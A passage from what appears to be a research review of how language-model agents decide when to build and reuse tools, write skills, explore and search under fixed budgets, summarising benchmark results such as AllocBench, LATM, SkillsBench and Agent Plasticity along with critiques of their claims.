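The best time to build a tool depends on what the models could have known about how often each kind of task would appear. Wang and Xu simulated 40,000 streams in which every mix of frequencies was equally likely beforehand, a reasonable assumption for an agent told only that there are eight kinds of task. Building at a kind's second appearance earned an average of 37.0 points, compared with 36.7 for building at the first and 35.5 for waiting until the third. A second appearance makes it more likely that a kind is among the three most frequent, but waiting for it loses a point and leaves less time to use the tool, which nearly cancels the benefit.

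On the benchmark's own streams, waiting for a kind of task to appear a second time before building a tool earned 43.0 points, while building at once earned 34.6. Nearly all of that gap comes from the benchmark's sharp division between common and rare kinds of task and its guaranteed early trap. The models had no information about either feature, and without it, building at once could be expected to score almost as well as waiting.

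The calculation does not explain the inconsistency between framings. The models had the same information about frequencies in all four framings, so if waiting was worthwhile with balls, it was equally worthwhile with code. The designed streams may also be closer to real work than the simulated ones, if users bring an agent a few recurring jobs and many one-off jobs. Wang and Xu acknowledge that real tasks are messier in other ways, because the boundaries between kinds of task are unclear and their frequencies change.

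Wang and Xu found better evidence of a real mistake in a follow-up with Haiku alone, where they deducted points for each tool and varied how many Haiku could make.

| Tools allowed | Charge per tool | Points with balls | Points with code | Best possible in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 37.5 | 32.7 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| 1 | 24 | −10.5 | −14.1 | 0.1 |
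| 3 | 24 | −33.4 | −38.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 24 | −61.8 | −68.5 | 0.1 |

If all mixes of frequencies are equally likely, a kind of problem that appears first in the stream will appear about 13 more times. A tool for it is worth around 14 points, so at a charge of 24 points it loses 10 on average. The agent can work this out without knowing how the streams were made. When claims required code, Haiku still claimed between 85% and 99% of new kinds the first time they appeared, for as long as it had claims left, which is a clear error that the design of the streams does not explain.

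Haiku's tendency to wait in the version with balls looks less impressive in the same table. At the higher charge, it almost never kept a colour at first sight, but it still kept at least one in every stream, although none was worth keeping, and lost 33 points with three tools allowed. *AllocBench* describes the models as near-optimal in the abstract framing, which is too generous for this case.

The table also shows that the effect of building early depends on the cap. With a cap of five tools and no charge, building early had no downside, because the agent had room for a tool for each of the three common kinds of task and for two mistakes.

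Both GPT models ran with reasoning switched off because the programming interface that Wang and Xu used did not support tools with it on. Wang and Xu argue that this can't explain the difference between framings, since the setting was the same in all of them, but the amount of reasoning still varied. The ball framing required a sentence or two of thought before each decision, while Sol produced no visible reasoning when it wrote scripts. This could partly explain Sol's jump from 39% to 100%. The Claude models wrote out some reasoning in every framing and still built early, so the main result does not depend on the GPT models.

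Wang and Xu suggest, but have not tested, having one agent decide which kinds of problem need a tool and another write it. A cruder option is a harness that blocks tool-building for a kind of task until that kind appears a second time. By their figures, this would lose nothing under the simulated frequencies and could gain eight points per stream under the benchmark's frequencies, provided the harness can detect when a kind of task has come up before.

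### Training a model to wait

Wang and Xu also tried to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open model that initially committed early in every framing, to follow the better policy. They ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on the ball game, using fresh streams. During training, a second network evaluated each decision and, unlike the model, had access to the true frequencies.

The training worked on the game it used. On streams the model had not trained on, the share of balls it kept at first sight fell from 74% to 6%. The habit carried over to coins in a treasure chest, arrows in a quiver and potions in a cauldron, where the share was 3%. It did not carry over to the mathematical problems. There, the first-sight share went from 62% to 69% with claims only, from 76% to 67% when claims required code, and from 91% to 95% with working scripts. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable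 from zero. In another run, Wang and Xu did not tell the model during training how many colours there were. The model learned less from the balls, reaching a first-sight share of 35%, and transferred no better.

Even with balls, the trained model collected only slightly more points than the original, 39.5 per stream against 37.2, and the difference could be chance. The trained model's score with code fell from 61% to 42%, but the drop is weak evidence about its judgement, because in 73% of those decisions it produced no valid choice, which the harness counted as a pass.

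The experiment covers one fairly small model trained only on balls, so it doesn't show that training on scripts would fail too. But it does count against the idea that these models have a single skill of investing wisely that can be taught in a game and then used anywhere. Wang and Xu suspect that models build tools early because they practiced coding on unrelated problems, where nothing built for one problem helps with the next.

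### Eight locked doors

In AllocBench, the agent knows exactly what a tool will do but has to guess how often it will need one. In a small pilot from *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026), the agent knows that it has eight locked doors to open, so it knows how many times it could use a tool. But it has to discover that a tool is possible and how to make it.

The agent can open the doors with keys it finds or with keys it makes. Examining a door yields the key to a random door, possibly one the agent already has. Collecting *n* different keys takes *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) examinations on average, and opening the doors takes another *n* actions, for a total of about 30 with eight doors. Examining a door also yields a part. There are three types of part, and one of the three pairs combines into a machine that makes the key to any door the agent chooses.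 With the machine, the agent needs one action to make a key and one to use it, so the ideal total is 2*n* + 1, or 17 for eight doors.

Using the machine first saves actions at three doors, where it takes 7 and collecting keys takes 8.5. With two doors, both routes take 5. The machine's count of 2*n* + 1 leaves out the search for the right pair. With that search, a competent agent needs 18 to 21 actions for eight doors. At three doors, two wasted attempts would cancel the saving. Klein-Seetharaman gave the parts and the machine random names, so that models could not rely on what they knew from similar games, and allowed 36 actions. Five models played eight episodes each.

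| Model | Opened all doors | Built the machine | Actions that made no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 29% |

Every agent that built the machine went on to use it. The problem was that agents took many actions that achieved nothing, such as trying pairs that did not combine, reopening a door, or making a key they already held. Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5 together built the machine in 19 episodes and still ran out of actions in eight of them. Only Opus and Sonnet ever finished by collecting keys without building the machine.

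The limit of 36 actions was generous enough that the machine was often unnecessary. A program that examined doors until it had all eight keys, and then opened them, would finish within the limit in about 82% of episodes. None of the five models did as well, and together they succeeded in 21 of 40 episodes. The pilot is therefore a weak test of whether models invest when they should, though it gives fairly good evidence of how carelessly they use a limited number of actions.

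The pilot can't rank the models. With eight episodes, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 76%, and six successes with one from 35% to 97%. The pilot is a one-page abstract for *Learning in an Agentic World*, a workshop that invited work in progress. Klein-Seetharaman lists the single environment, single budget and small sample among its limitations. The pilot is also not fully independent of AllocBench, since Klein-Seetharaman works at Sea12 Technologies, which supported the AllocBench study.

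The two results conflict less than they seem to, because waiting was useful only in AllocBench. There, the agent could learn which kinds of problem were common by waiting, but the models with scripts did not wait. In the locked-doors game, the tool was certain to be used eight times, and three uses were enough to justify building it. Building early was therefore right, but the models did so inefficiently.

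Both studies tested Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. Opus wrote nearly all its scripts at the first opportunity, yet it built the machine in only three of eight episodes, fewer than any other model. If that difference holds up in a larger sample, a general tendency to build tools can't explain it. A more important factor may be that coding models routinely write scripts but don't routinely combine parts with unfamiliar names.

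## Whether agents reuse the tools and skills they make

Most agents in AllocBench wrote a script as soon as they saw a new kind of problem, but a tool is worth the effort of making it only if the agent uses it again. Reuse was easy in the locked-doors game because the next locked door made the machine's purpose obvious. Ordinary work gives weaker cues. An agent with many saved tools and varied tasks has to notice that one of the tools fits the current task before it can benefit.

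### The first tool-making systems

In 2023, several groups began letting language models keep the programs they wrote. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stored its skills as programs in a library. CREATOR had a model write a general tool for each problem and then apply it to that problem's details, which can help even if the tool is never reused. TroVE, from 2024, solves word problems by writing Python and keeps useful functions in a shared toolbox that it prunes periodically.

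The clearest economic case came from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. Their system, LATM, divides the work between GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call. It handles each kind of problem in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads three examples and writes a Python function that should solve any problem of that kind. If the function crashes, GPT-4 sees the error message and tries again.
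2. GPT-4 turns three more examples into tests that call the function, and runs them.
3. The system packages the function with those tests, which show how to turn a question into a function call.
4. For each later problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the package and writes the call, and the computer runs it.

Cai and colleagues tested the result on 240 problems of each kind.

| Kind of problem | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool | GPT-4 alone |
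|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order from clues | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Closing open brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% |

"Large Language Models as Tool Makers" (LATM) reports the saving as a formula and a price ratio, not as a measured cost. If a GPT-4 call costs *C* and a GPT-3.5 Turbo call costs *c*, then solving *n* problems with GPT-4 costs *nC*, while LATM costs *nc* plus the one-time cost of making the tool. Suppose *C* is 15 times *c* and making the tool takes ten GPT-4 calls. Solving 240 problems then costs as much as 26 GPT-4 calls instead of 240, and the tool breaks even on the 11th problem.

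Two features of the experiment favour the tools. First, the models working alone reasoned in words and could not run code, so some of the improvement may come from running any program at all, even one written afresh for each problem. Second, reuse was certain because all 240 problems were of the same kind and the harness gave the model the right tool. In a separate test with mixed problems, a third model chose the right tool from the collection 95% of the time, but it had only six kinds of problem to tell apart.

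### Libraries that agents hardly used

Later systems for mathematics worked on more varied problems. LEGO-Prover turns proofs in ordinary language into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It stores lemmas, which are small proved results, to use in later proofs. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) reports that this growing library continuously improves the model's ability.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, counted how often LEGO-Prover reused the lemmas it had learned. It had learned more than 20,000, and about 6% of them were given to the model in a successful attempt. They searched the published solutions for the exact text of each of these lemmas, then for its name alone in case the model had reworded it. A lemma that appeared in two solutions counted as reused once. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three,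 even by name.

TroVE had no published logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it again on 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset. TroVE finished with 15 functions of its own. Two of them, which test whether a number is a perfect square or a prime, accounted for all three cases in which a reused function led to a correct answer.

Both systems nevertheless had higher reported accuracy than their rivals. To find out why, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues prevented reuse. When they gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, it solved only one fewer problem in a sample of 12. When they stopped TroVE from importing functions from its toolbox, it did better in three of the four subjects they tried. They suggested that LEGO-Prover gains from self-correction, because it retries lemmas that Isabelle has rejected, and that TroVE gains from generating 15 answers to each problem and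 taking the most common one.

Tests with equal budgets support a simpler explanation, that TroVE's reported advantage came mostly from extra attempts rather than from its toolbox. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, concluded that the original comparison had probably allowed the system without a toolbox far fewer attempts. With 15 attempts per problem, that system solved 24% of the problems, twice the published figure. TroVE solved 25% after they fixed a fault in how it chose among answers, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The simpler explanation is close to the earlier one, since voting helps only a system that has generated several answers.

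LEGO-Prover's advantage over a simpler system also disappeared when both had the same computing budget. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by the simpler system. On a tenth of the test problems, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% and the simpler system 19.4% when both had the same number of attempts. When LEGO-Prover was limited to the simpler system's computing budget, it solved 15.3%. In one set of 189 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, 13 contained a stored lemma word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution.

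The choice of problems may partly explain the low reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that the questions in MATH are too diverse for shared functions, and that Python's standard libraries already contain most of what the questions have in common. If so, few tools made for these tasks would be needed often enough to save more effort than they took to make, however well the agent used them. The results are therefore weak evidence about streams with many similar tasks, such as Cai and colleagues' 240 problems of one kind.

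### Tools for a single repair

Live-SWE-agent builds tools for the software bug it is currently fixing, so it doesn't need to predict later tasks. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with an agent of about 100 lines of code that could only run shell commands. They added instructions for writing tools as scripts, and prompted the model after every step to consider whether a new tool would help.

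On 500 faults from real software projects, this raised the share of successful repairs by 3 to 5 percentage points with each of four models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest increase, from 70.6% to 75.4%. Its average cost rose from 56 to 68 cents a fault, or about $2.50 for each additional repair. With GPT-5, the average cost fell by a cent a fault.

The message after each step seems to matter a lot. In a smaller test on 50 faults, Claude 4.5 Sonnet repaired 62% without tools, 64% when only the opening instructions mentioned tools, and 76% when the message was added. The agent made only slightly more tools with the message, 3.3 per fault instead of 2.9, but Xia and colleagues think those tools were better suited to the fault. The message may also have helped by making the model reconsider its approach. They did not test this by giving the message to an agent that could not make tools. The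 effect was the opposite for GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, whose success rate fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each repair, so these gains count as task effort under the stricter standard, which requires reuse on later tasks. Some of the discarded tools might well have been worth keeping, because the agent repeatedly wrote general scripts for searching and editing code in different projects. Xia and colleagues propose saving such tools for later tasks.

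Saving a tool does not guarantee that the agent will use it. In *Can coding agents self-improve?*, a 2025 post for the newsletter Latent Space, Alessio described asking GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to build whatever tools would make them more productive. He then had each model rewrite a small podcasting application with the tools available. Both nearly succeeded at the first attempt, and both reported afterwards that they had used none of the tools they had built. GPT-5 then made a tool for a problem it had run into with the application's message queue. On a second attempt, it ran into the problem again and ignored the tool. This was one person's trial on one task, and it relies on the models' own accounts of what they did.

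### Skills written by agents and by people

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, made a much larger comparison, using 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software engineering. Most of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours. Agents attempted each task without skills and with skills written by people. In a third condition, run for three combinations of harness and model, the agent wrote its own skills. One session read the task and wrote the skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with those skills available.

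| Harness and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The human-written skills show that agents can benefit from saved instructions, though the benchmark probably overstates how much. Li and colleagues dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also screened out skills that contained answers. But Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that some of the remaining skills are close to solution guides. For example, the skills for a task about finding days on which rivers flooded describe how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days.

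It is harder to explain why agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined a few runs, chosen because the results differed sharply between conditions. In ten of twelve runs, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent had already found a correct answer in the session meant for writing skills, but it followed its instructions not to solve the task and used up the run on writing. Some skills contained mistakes. One stated as fact that a 3D scan was measured in millimetres, and the agent that relied on it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. This example is uncertain, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

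Unused skills can explain why the agents did not improve, but not why they got worse. A new session that never opens its skills should do about as well as one that has none, yet the Codex and Gemini agents scored more than 11 points lower. Missing runs could account for one to three points of that. The rest is unexplained, so the size of the loss is less certain than the absence of a gain. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the average loss was only 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The tasks have changed since then, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

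In this test, the agents also wrote their skills before anyone had attempted the task, so they had no failures to learn from and no feedback on whether the skills worked.

### Learning from repeated games

In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), agents played chess, Go on a small board, and Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The models' weights stayed fixed, and every game began with an empty context window. Only saved Python tools, strategies and notes carried over from one game to the next.

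In each of 20 rounds, the agent played a set of training games. The same model then studied the game records and, for chess, a strong chess program's rating of every move. It used these to revise the artifacts, which the harness accepted only if they passed basic checks. At the start and after every round, the agent also played held-out games that it never studied, some against opponents of similar strength to those in training and some against stronger ones.

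Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain in held-out score per unit of learning cost. If *S*₀ is the score before any learning, *S*ₜ the score after *t* rounds and *C*ₜ the learning cost up to then, plasticity is

(*S*ₜ − *S*₀) / *C*ₜ,

which they express in points per $1,000. The cost covers playing the training games and revising the artifacts, including revisions that the harness rejected, but leaves out the held-out games. Because the ratio falls if an agent keeps spending after it has stopped improving, they fit a smooth curve to the scores and measure plasticity at the point where the curve has made 90% of its total rise. A model whose rise to that point is less than ten points receives a zero.

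The table shows scores against the harder set of chess opponents, with a draw counting as half a win, and plasticity across all three board games.

| Model | Chess score before learning | Average chess score, rounds 16 to 20 | Points gained per $1,000, all board games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0 | 36.9 | 298 |

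Fable 5 reached the highest level across the board games, while Sol improved at the lowest cost per point. At these rates, a gain of 30 points costs about $100 with Sol and $530 with Fable 5. But Sol ended its chess training at about the level where Fable 5 started. Someone who needs a strong player would choose Fable 5 despite its higher learning cost, especially if they can spread that cost over many games. Other models gained little. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 14 points per $1,000, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of Sol, showed no reliable improvement.

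The improvements came largely from programs the agents wrote. After its first round, Sol wrote a chess engine (a program that searches ahead for good moves) and left a note for later sessions to run it immediately. By round 18, the engine was choosing every move. Fable 5 also wrote an engine and fixed it after specific mistakes. When one game reached the move limit and counted as a loss, Fable 5 changed the engine to value draws more highly as the limit approached.

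The agents had the same allowance of model calls in every chess game, so their later scores, unlike TroVE's, do not simply reflect more attempts. It is still unclear how much the experience of earlier games contributed, because Singh and colleagues did not test agents that revised their tools on the same budget without seeing any game records. A model might write a good chess engine without that experience.

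### A different order in NetHack

The ranking changed in NetHack, a long dungeon exploration game in which the player sees only part of the map. Six models went through 40 rounds, in each of which they played ten new games and then studied them. Sol's average score fell from about 570 in the first few rounds to 420 in the last few. Opus 5, second to Sol in efficiency on the board games, rose only from about 1,500 to 1,900. Only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly improved, from about 2,000 to 6,000. Fable 5 did not play NetHack and Opus 5.5 did not play the board games, so the experiment can't show how those two compare.

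Each model had only one run, and NetHack scores vary widely. Three games supplied 69% of Opus 5.5's total in one of its best rounds. Anthropic's models also used the Claude Code harness, while OpenAI's used Codex, so part of the difference may come from the harness. Even so, Sol's decline is a good reason not to treat plasticity as a fixed property of a model.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules, and also found that the model with the highest average score, Opus 5.5, was not the one that improved most. Between early and late attempts, Qwen 3.8 Max improved by 25.2 points, Opus 5.5 by 23.0 and Sol by 14.5. These figures measure improvement per attempt and ignore cost, so they do not contradict Sol's efficiency in the board games.

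### Bad investments and bad use

An agent that fails to improve may have made poor tools, or it may have made good ones and neglected them. To tell these apart, Singh and colleagues sorted the agents' mistakes in the board games into three categories:

- **No relevant artifact existed.** The agent had not made anything that addressed the mistake.
- **A relevant artifact existed, but the agent did not use it.** This points to bad use, although ignoring a tool is sensible if the tool is bad.
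- **The agent used a relevant artifact, and the failure remained.** Either the artifact was poor, which makes it a bad investment, or the agent applied it badly.

In chess, the models that improved least usually left their artifacts unused. Luna used none at about 98% of the moves where one was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used none at 87%. For Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Sol, the figure was between 2% and 6%. These four made fewer mistakes per move, and they were using a relevant artifact when they made 83% to 99% of their mistakes. Failure to use artifacts therefore can't be what limits them now. It also can't explain the differences among them, since Opus 4.8 used its artifacts about as regularly as Fable 5 but won far fewer games.

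More use did not always bring better results. In Go, Opus 4.8 raised the share of moves at which it used an artifact without an identified mistake from about 60% to 93%, but its held-out score fell from 40 to between 10 and 25. In chess, GPT-5.5 used its artifacts at nearly every relevant move in rounds 2 to 8 but at half or fewer from round 9, although the artifacts had not changed.

Some artifacts did harm. Luna had been losing games by running out of model calls, and by round 20 its notes included an instruction to save calls by playing the first move on the list of legal moves. It did this at every move of one held-out game, giving away a knight and allowing checkmate. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against a particular knight capture but continued to make it, because its list of prepared opening moves took effect before the rules did.

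Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the models under test, assigned the labels by reading the game records. A claim that an agent used an artifact had to match a record of the agent opening or running it, but whether the artifact was relevant was a matter of judgement. Because the labels are observational, they can't show what would have happened if the agent had used a neglected tool or had a better one. Singh and colleagues tested an artifact's effect directly in one small case. Sol had added a losing opening move to a list of moves to avoid, and when they deleted the entry, Sol's engine played the move again.

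Liu, Ji and colleagues ran a broader experiment of this kind, but with skills written by people. On 84 SkillsBench tasks, they compared agents told to load every skill with agents that chose which ones to load.

| Model | No skills | Agent chooses | Instructed to load all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20.5% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 38.9% | 38.5% |

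When the models could choose whether to load skills, Qwen lost nearly half the available gain, Claude about a fifth and Kimi none. Claude lost more when the right skills were mixed with irrelevant ones. It loaded all the right ones in only 31% of runs, down from 49%, and its success rate fell to 43.5%. A harness that requires an agent to load its skills can therefore help some models considerably when the skills are good. The same requirement could hurt performance when the agent wrote the skills itself, since Luna would have played better chess by ignoring its notes.

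## Gathering context and keeping memories under a fixed budget

An agent uses tokens to read its saved skills and notes, and to read files and web pages before it acts. An agent with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how much to find out about the current task and how much to store for later ones.

### The value of information

Suppose an agent has to import a data file. It thinks there is a 70% chance that commas separate the columns and a 30% chance that semicolons do, and a failed import wastes 10,000 tokens. If it guesses commas, it wastes 3,000 tokens on average. Reading the first line of the file would show which one is right, so the value of that information is 3,000 tokens. If reading the line takes 500 tokens, the agent saves 2,500 tokens on average by reading it first. An agent that was already 96% sure would waste only 400 tokens on average by guessing, so it should guess.

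Unreliable information is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose the agent can't open the file but can consult documentation that is right 90% of the time. For the agent that is 70% sure of commas, following the documentation cuts the average waste from 3,000 tokens to 1,000. For an agent that is 90% sure, the documentation is worthless, because even if it specifies semicolons, the two possibilities only become equally likely and the agent has no reason to change its guess.

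### Exploring a hidden map

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents explore when general knowledge can't help them. The agent moves one cell at a time through a grid and sees only which directions are open. Some cells hold subtasks, labelled with random codes such as D7UX. Before finishing a subtask, the agent may have to finish any one, or all, of a set of other subtasks, and it learns of these requirements only when it reaches the cell. The agent must finish a goal subtask, and its move limit is three times the number of open cells.

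Nobody can name the best route without seeing the hidden map, so Park and colleagues count only moves that no reasonable strategy would include. At every step they list the agent's useful destinations:

- If no known subtask is ready to finish, the agent must explore, and the destinations are the unvisited cells next to visited ones.
- If the goal is ready, the agent must go there. If no unvisited cells remain, it must go to a subtask that is ready. They call this exploitation, which corresponds to task effort.
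- If there are both unvisited cells and ready subtasks, but the goal isn't ready, either kind of destination will do.

A move that brings the agent closer to none of its destinations is an error. That rule alone would let an agent pace back and forth between two destinations forever, since every move brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also examine the path since the agent last entered a new cell or finished a subtask, and calculate

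*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*,

where *c* is the number of loops in the path, *e* counts crossings between the same two cells beyond the second, and *n* counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. When there are several destinations, any move that raises *S* is an error too. An agent can go down a dead end and back once without penalty, but not start down it again.

Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1%. The game's design partly explains this result, because an agent can't finish a subtask it hasn't found. The measure also detects aimless movement better than a poor division of effort. If an agent keeps exploring new cells when a subtask is ready, this doesn't count as an error, however long it delays the subtask. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1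 Pro, both had a 100% success rate, but Gemini kept exploring new cells in the second half of its games, while Opus tended to head straight for its target.

Much of the weaker models' trouble was keeping track of what they had seen. Park and colleagues had the harness add to every prompt a list of the visited cells, the reachable unvisited cells and the subtasks that were ready. The agent could have worked out all of this from earlier observations. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63% to 93% over 27 games, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52% to 89%. Successful games also became shorter, falling from about 93 moves to 67. Memory within a single task can therefore be very useful, even though it is not a capability investment under the stricter standard.

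### Searching when the model already knows

Web searches are also exploration, and their value depends on what the model knows without them. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) tested seven models on the same questions under three conditions: without a tool, with a required tool call, and with the choice left to the model. The table shows five of the models on 500 requests to describe people, places and other things that had come up in real chats. Another language model scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The last column uses the better of the tool-free and required-call answers to each question.

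| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses (share searched) | Best in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

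Llama searched every time and Mistral never did, so neither model's choice depended on the question. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but it scored no better than if it had never searched, which suggests that it searched on the wrong questions. GPT-OSS-120B answered 150 of the questions well by itself, but forcing it to search made 48 of those answers worse. Searching improved its answers to 154 of the 350 questions where it needed help.

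The hindsight column overstates what better choices could achieve. Answers vary from run to run, especially for GPT-5.5, which ran with more randomness than the other models. Because of this variation, picking the better of two answers raises the average even if searching makes no difference. The gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is therefore partly due to chance, which no agent could predict.

Models may have better information about when they need tools than their choices suggest. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on tasks that ranged from adding 20 and 20 to arithmetic with trillions. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive usually reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, and this made most models much less accurate.

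Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, recorded before the models began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier correctly identified which was which 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Based on its prediction, they began the model's reply with a sentence for or against using a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.

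### Estimating the remaining budget

Whether an agent has enough budget for another search depends on how much the rest of the task will use. Bai and colleagues found that agents predict this poorly before they start, but agents might do better once they have seen how the work is going. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on four kinds of work: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; questions that need several searches; software repairs; and warehouse management. They recorded each run in full, then showed the model the record up to each step and asked it to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

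The ranges were usually wrong. On software repairs, they contained the true figure 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. When a range missed, it was more often too low than too high, for every model and every kind of work. Models that were better at the task were not reliably better at estimating. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired the most faults, 72%, but its ranges contained the true figure 30% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.2 Instant achieved this partly by giving wider ranges, and Opus did better on a score that also rewards narrow ones.

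Models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and mostly switched to "impossible" in the last fifth. Stopping at the first "impossible" would still have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't subtract the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every step.

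Training helped more with recognising failure than with estimating amounts. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went from 26% to about 90% accuracy at judging whether a Sokoban run would succeed. After further training, its estimated ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time, up from about 11%. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different kind of work, the models kept only 17% to 36% of their score. An agent that underestimates how much of its budget the current task still needs will tend to think it has more left for exploration or investment than it does.

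### Giving the agent the odds

If agents choose badly because they lack good probabilities, a harness could supply them. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their first test was a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can guess a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the prize by a discount *γ* between 0 and 1. With the probabilities in its prompt, the model followed the paper's optimal strategy in 94% of games, compared with 23% without them. The 23% result is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, since the strategy depends on odds the model had not been given. But reasoning did matter, because with the odds supplied and reasoning switched off, the model followed the strategy in only 20% of games.

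The same trade-off applies when the model can either answer a question from memory or search first. If its chance of being right is *p* from memory and *q* after searching, it should search when *γq* is at least *p*, where *γ* is the fraction of the reward left after the search. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.8, it should search if at least half the reward would be left. To estimate *p*, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence using results on other questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

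On 1,000 questions, where a search reduced the reward for a right answer to between 10% and 65%, the results were as follows:

| Policy | Share searched | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 0.213 |
| Model chooses | 61% | 0.283 |
| Model chooses, with corrected odds | 65% | 0.293 |

The odds made the model more sensitive to the penalty for searching, but added only 0.01 to its reward. Results were similar in a file-reading task much like the earlier example, where the agent could test the file's format or run its code and see whether it worked. After reinforcement learning, the agent always ran a test first, even when the penalty for running code was small. An agent trained with format predictions from a separate small network adapted to the penalties, but its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 instead of 0.259. The network based its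 predictions on familiar patterns in file names, and an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of task would have no such patterns from which to estimate odds.

Another option is for the harness to make the decision instead of the agent. In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the harness choose how many tools to offer before the agent starts. The simplest version of their rule adds the next tool on a ranked list if the expected gain in task value, divided by the tool's cost, is at least a set threshold. In a test with retail tasks, their trained version offered an average of 4.4 tools instead of seven, with a comparable success rate.

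### Memories compared with extra steps

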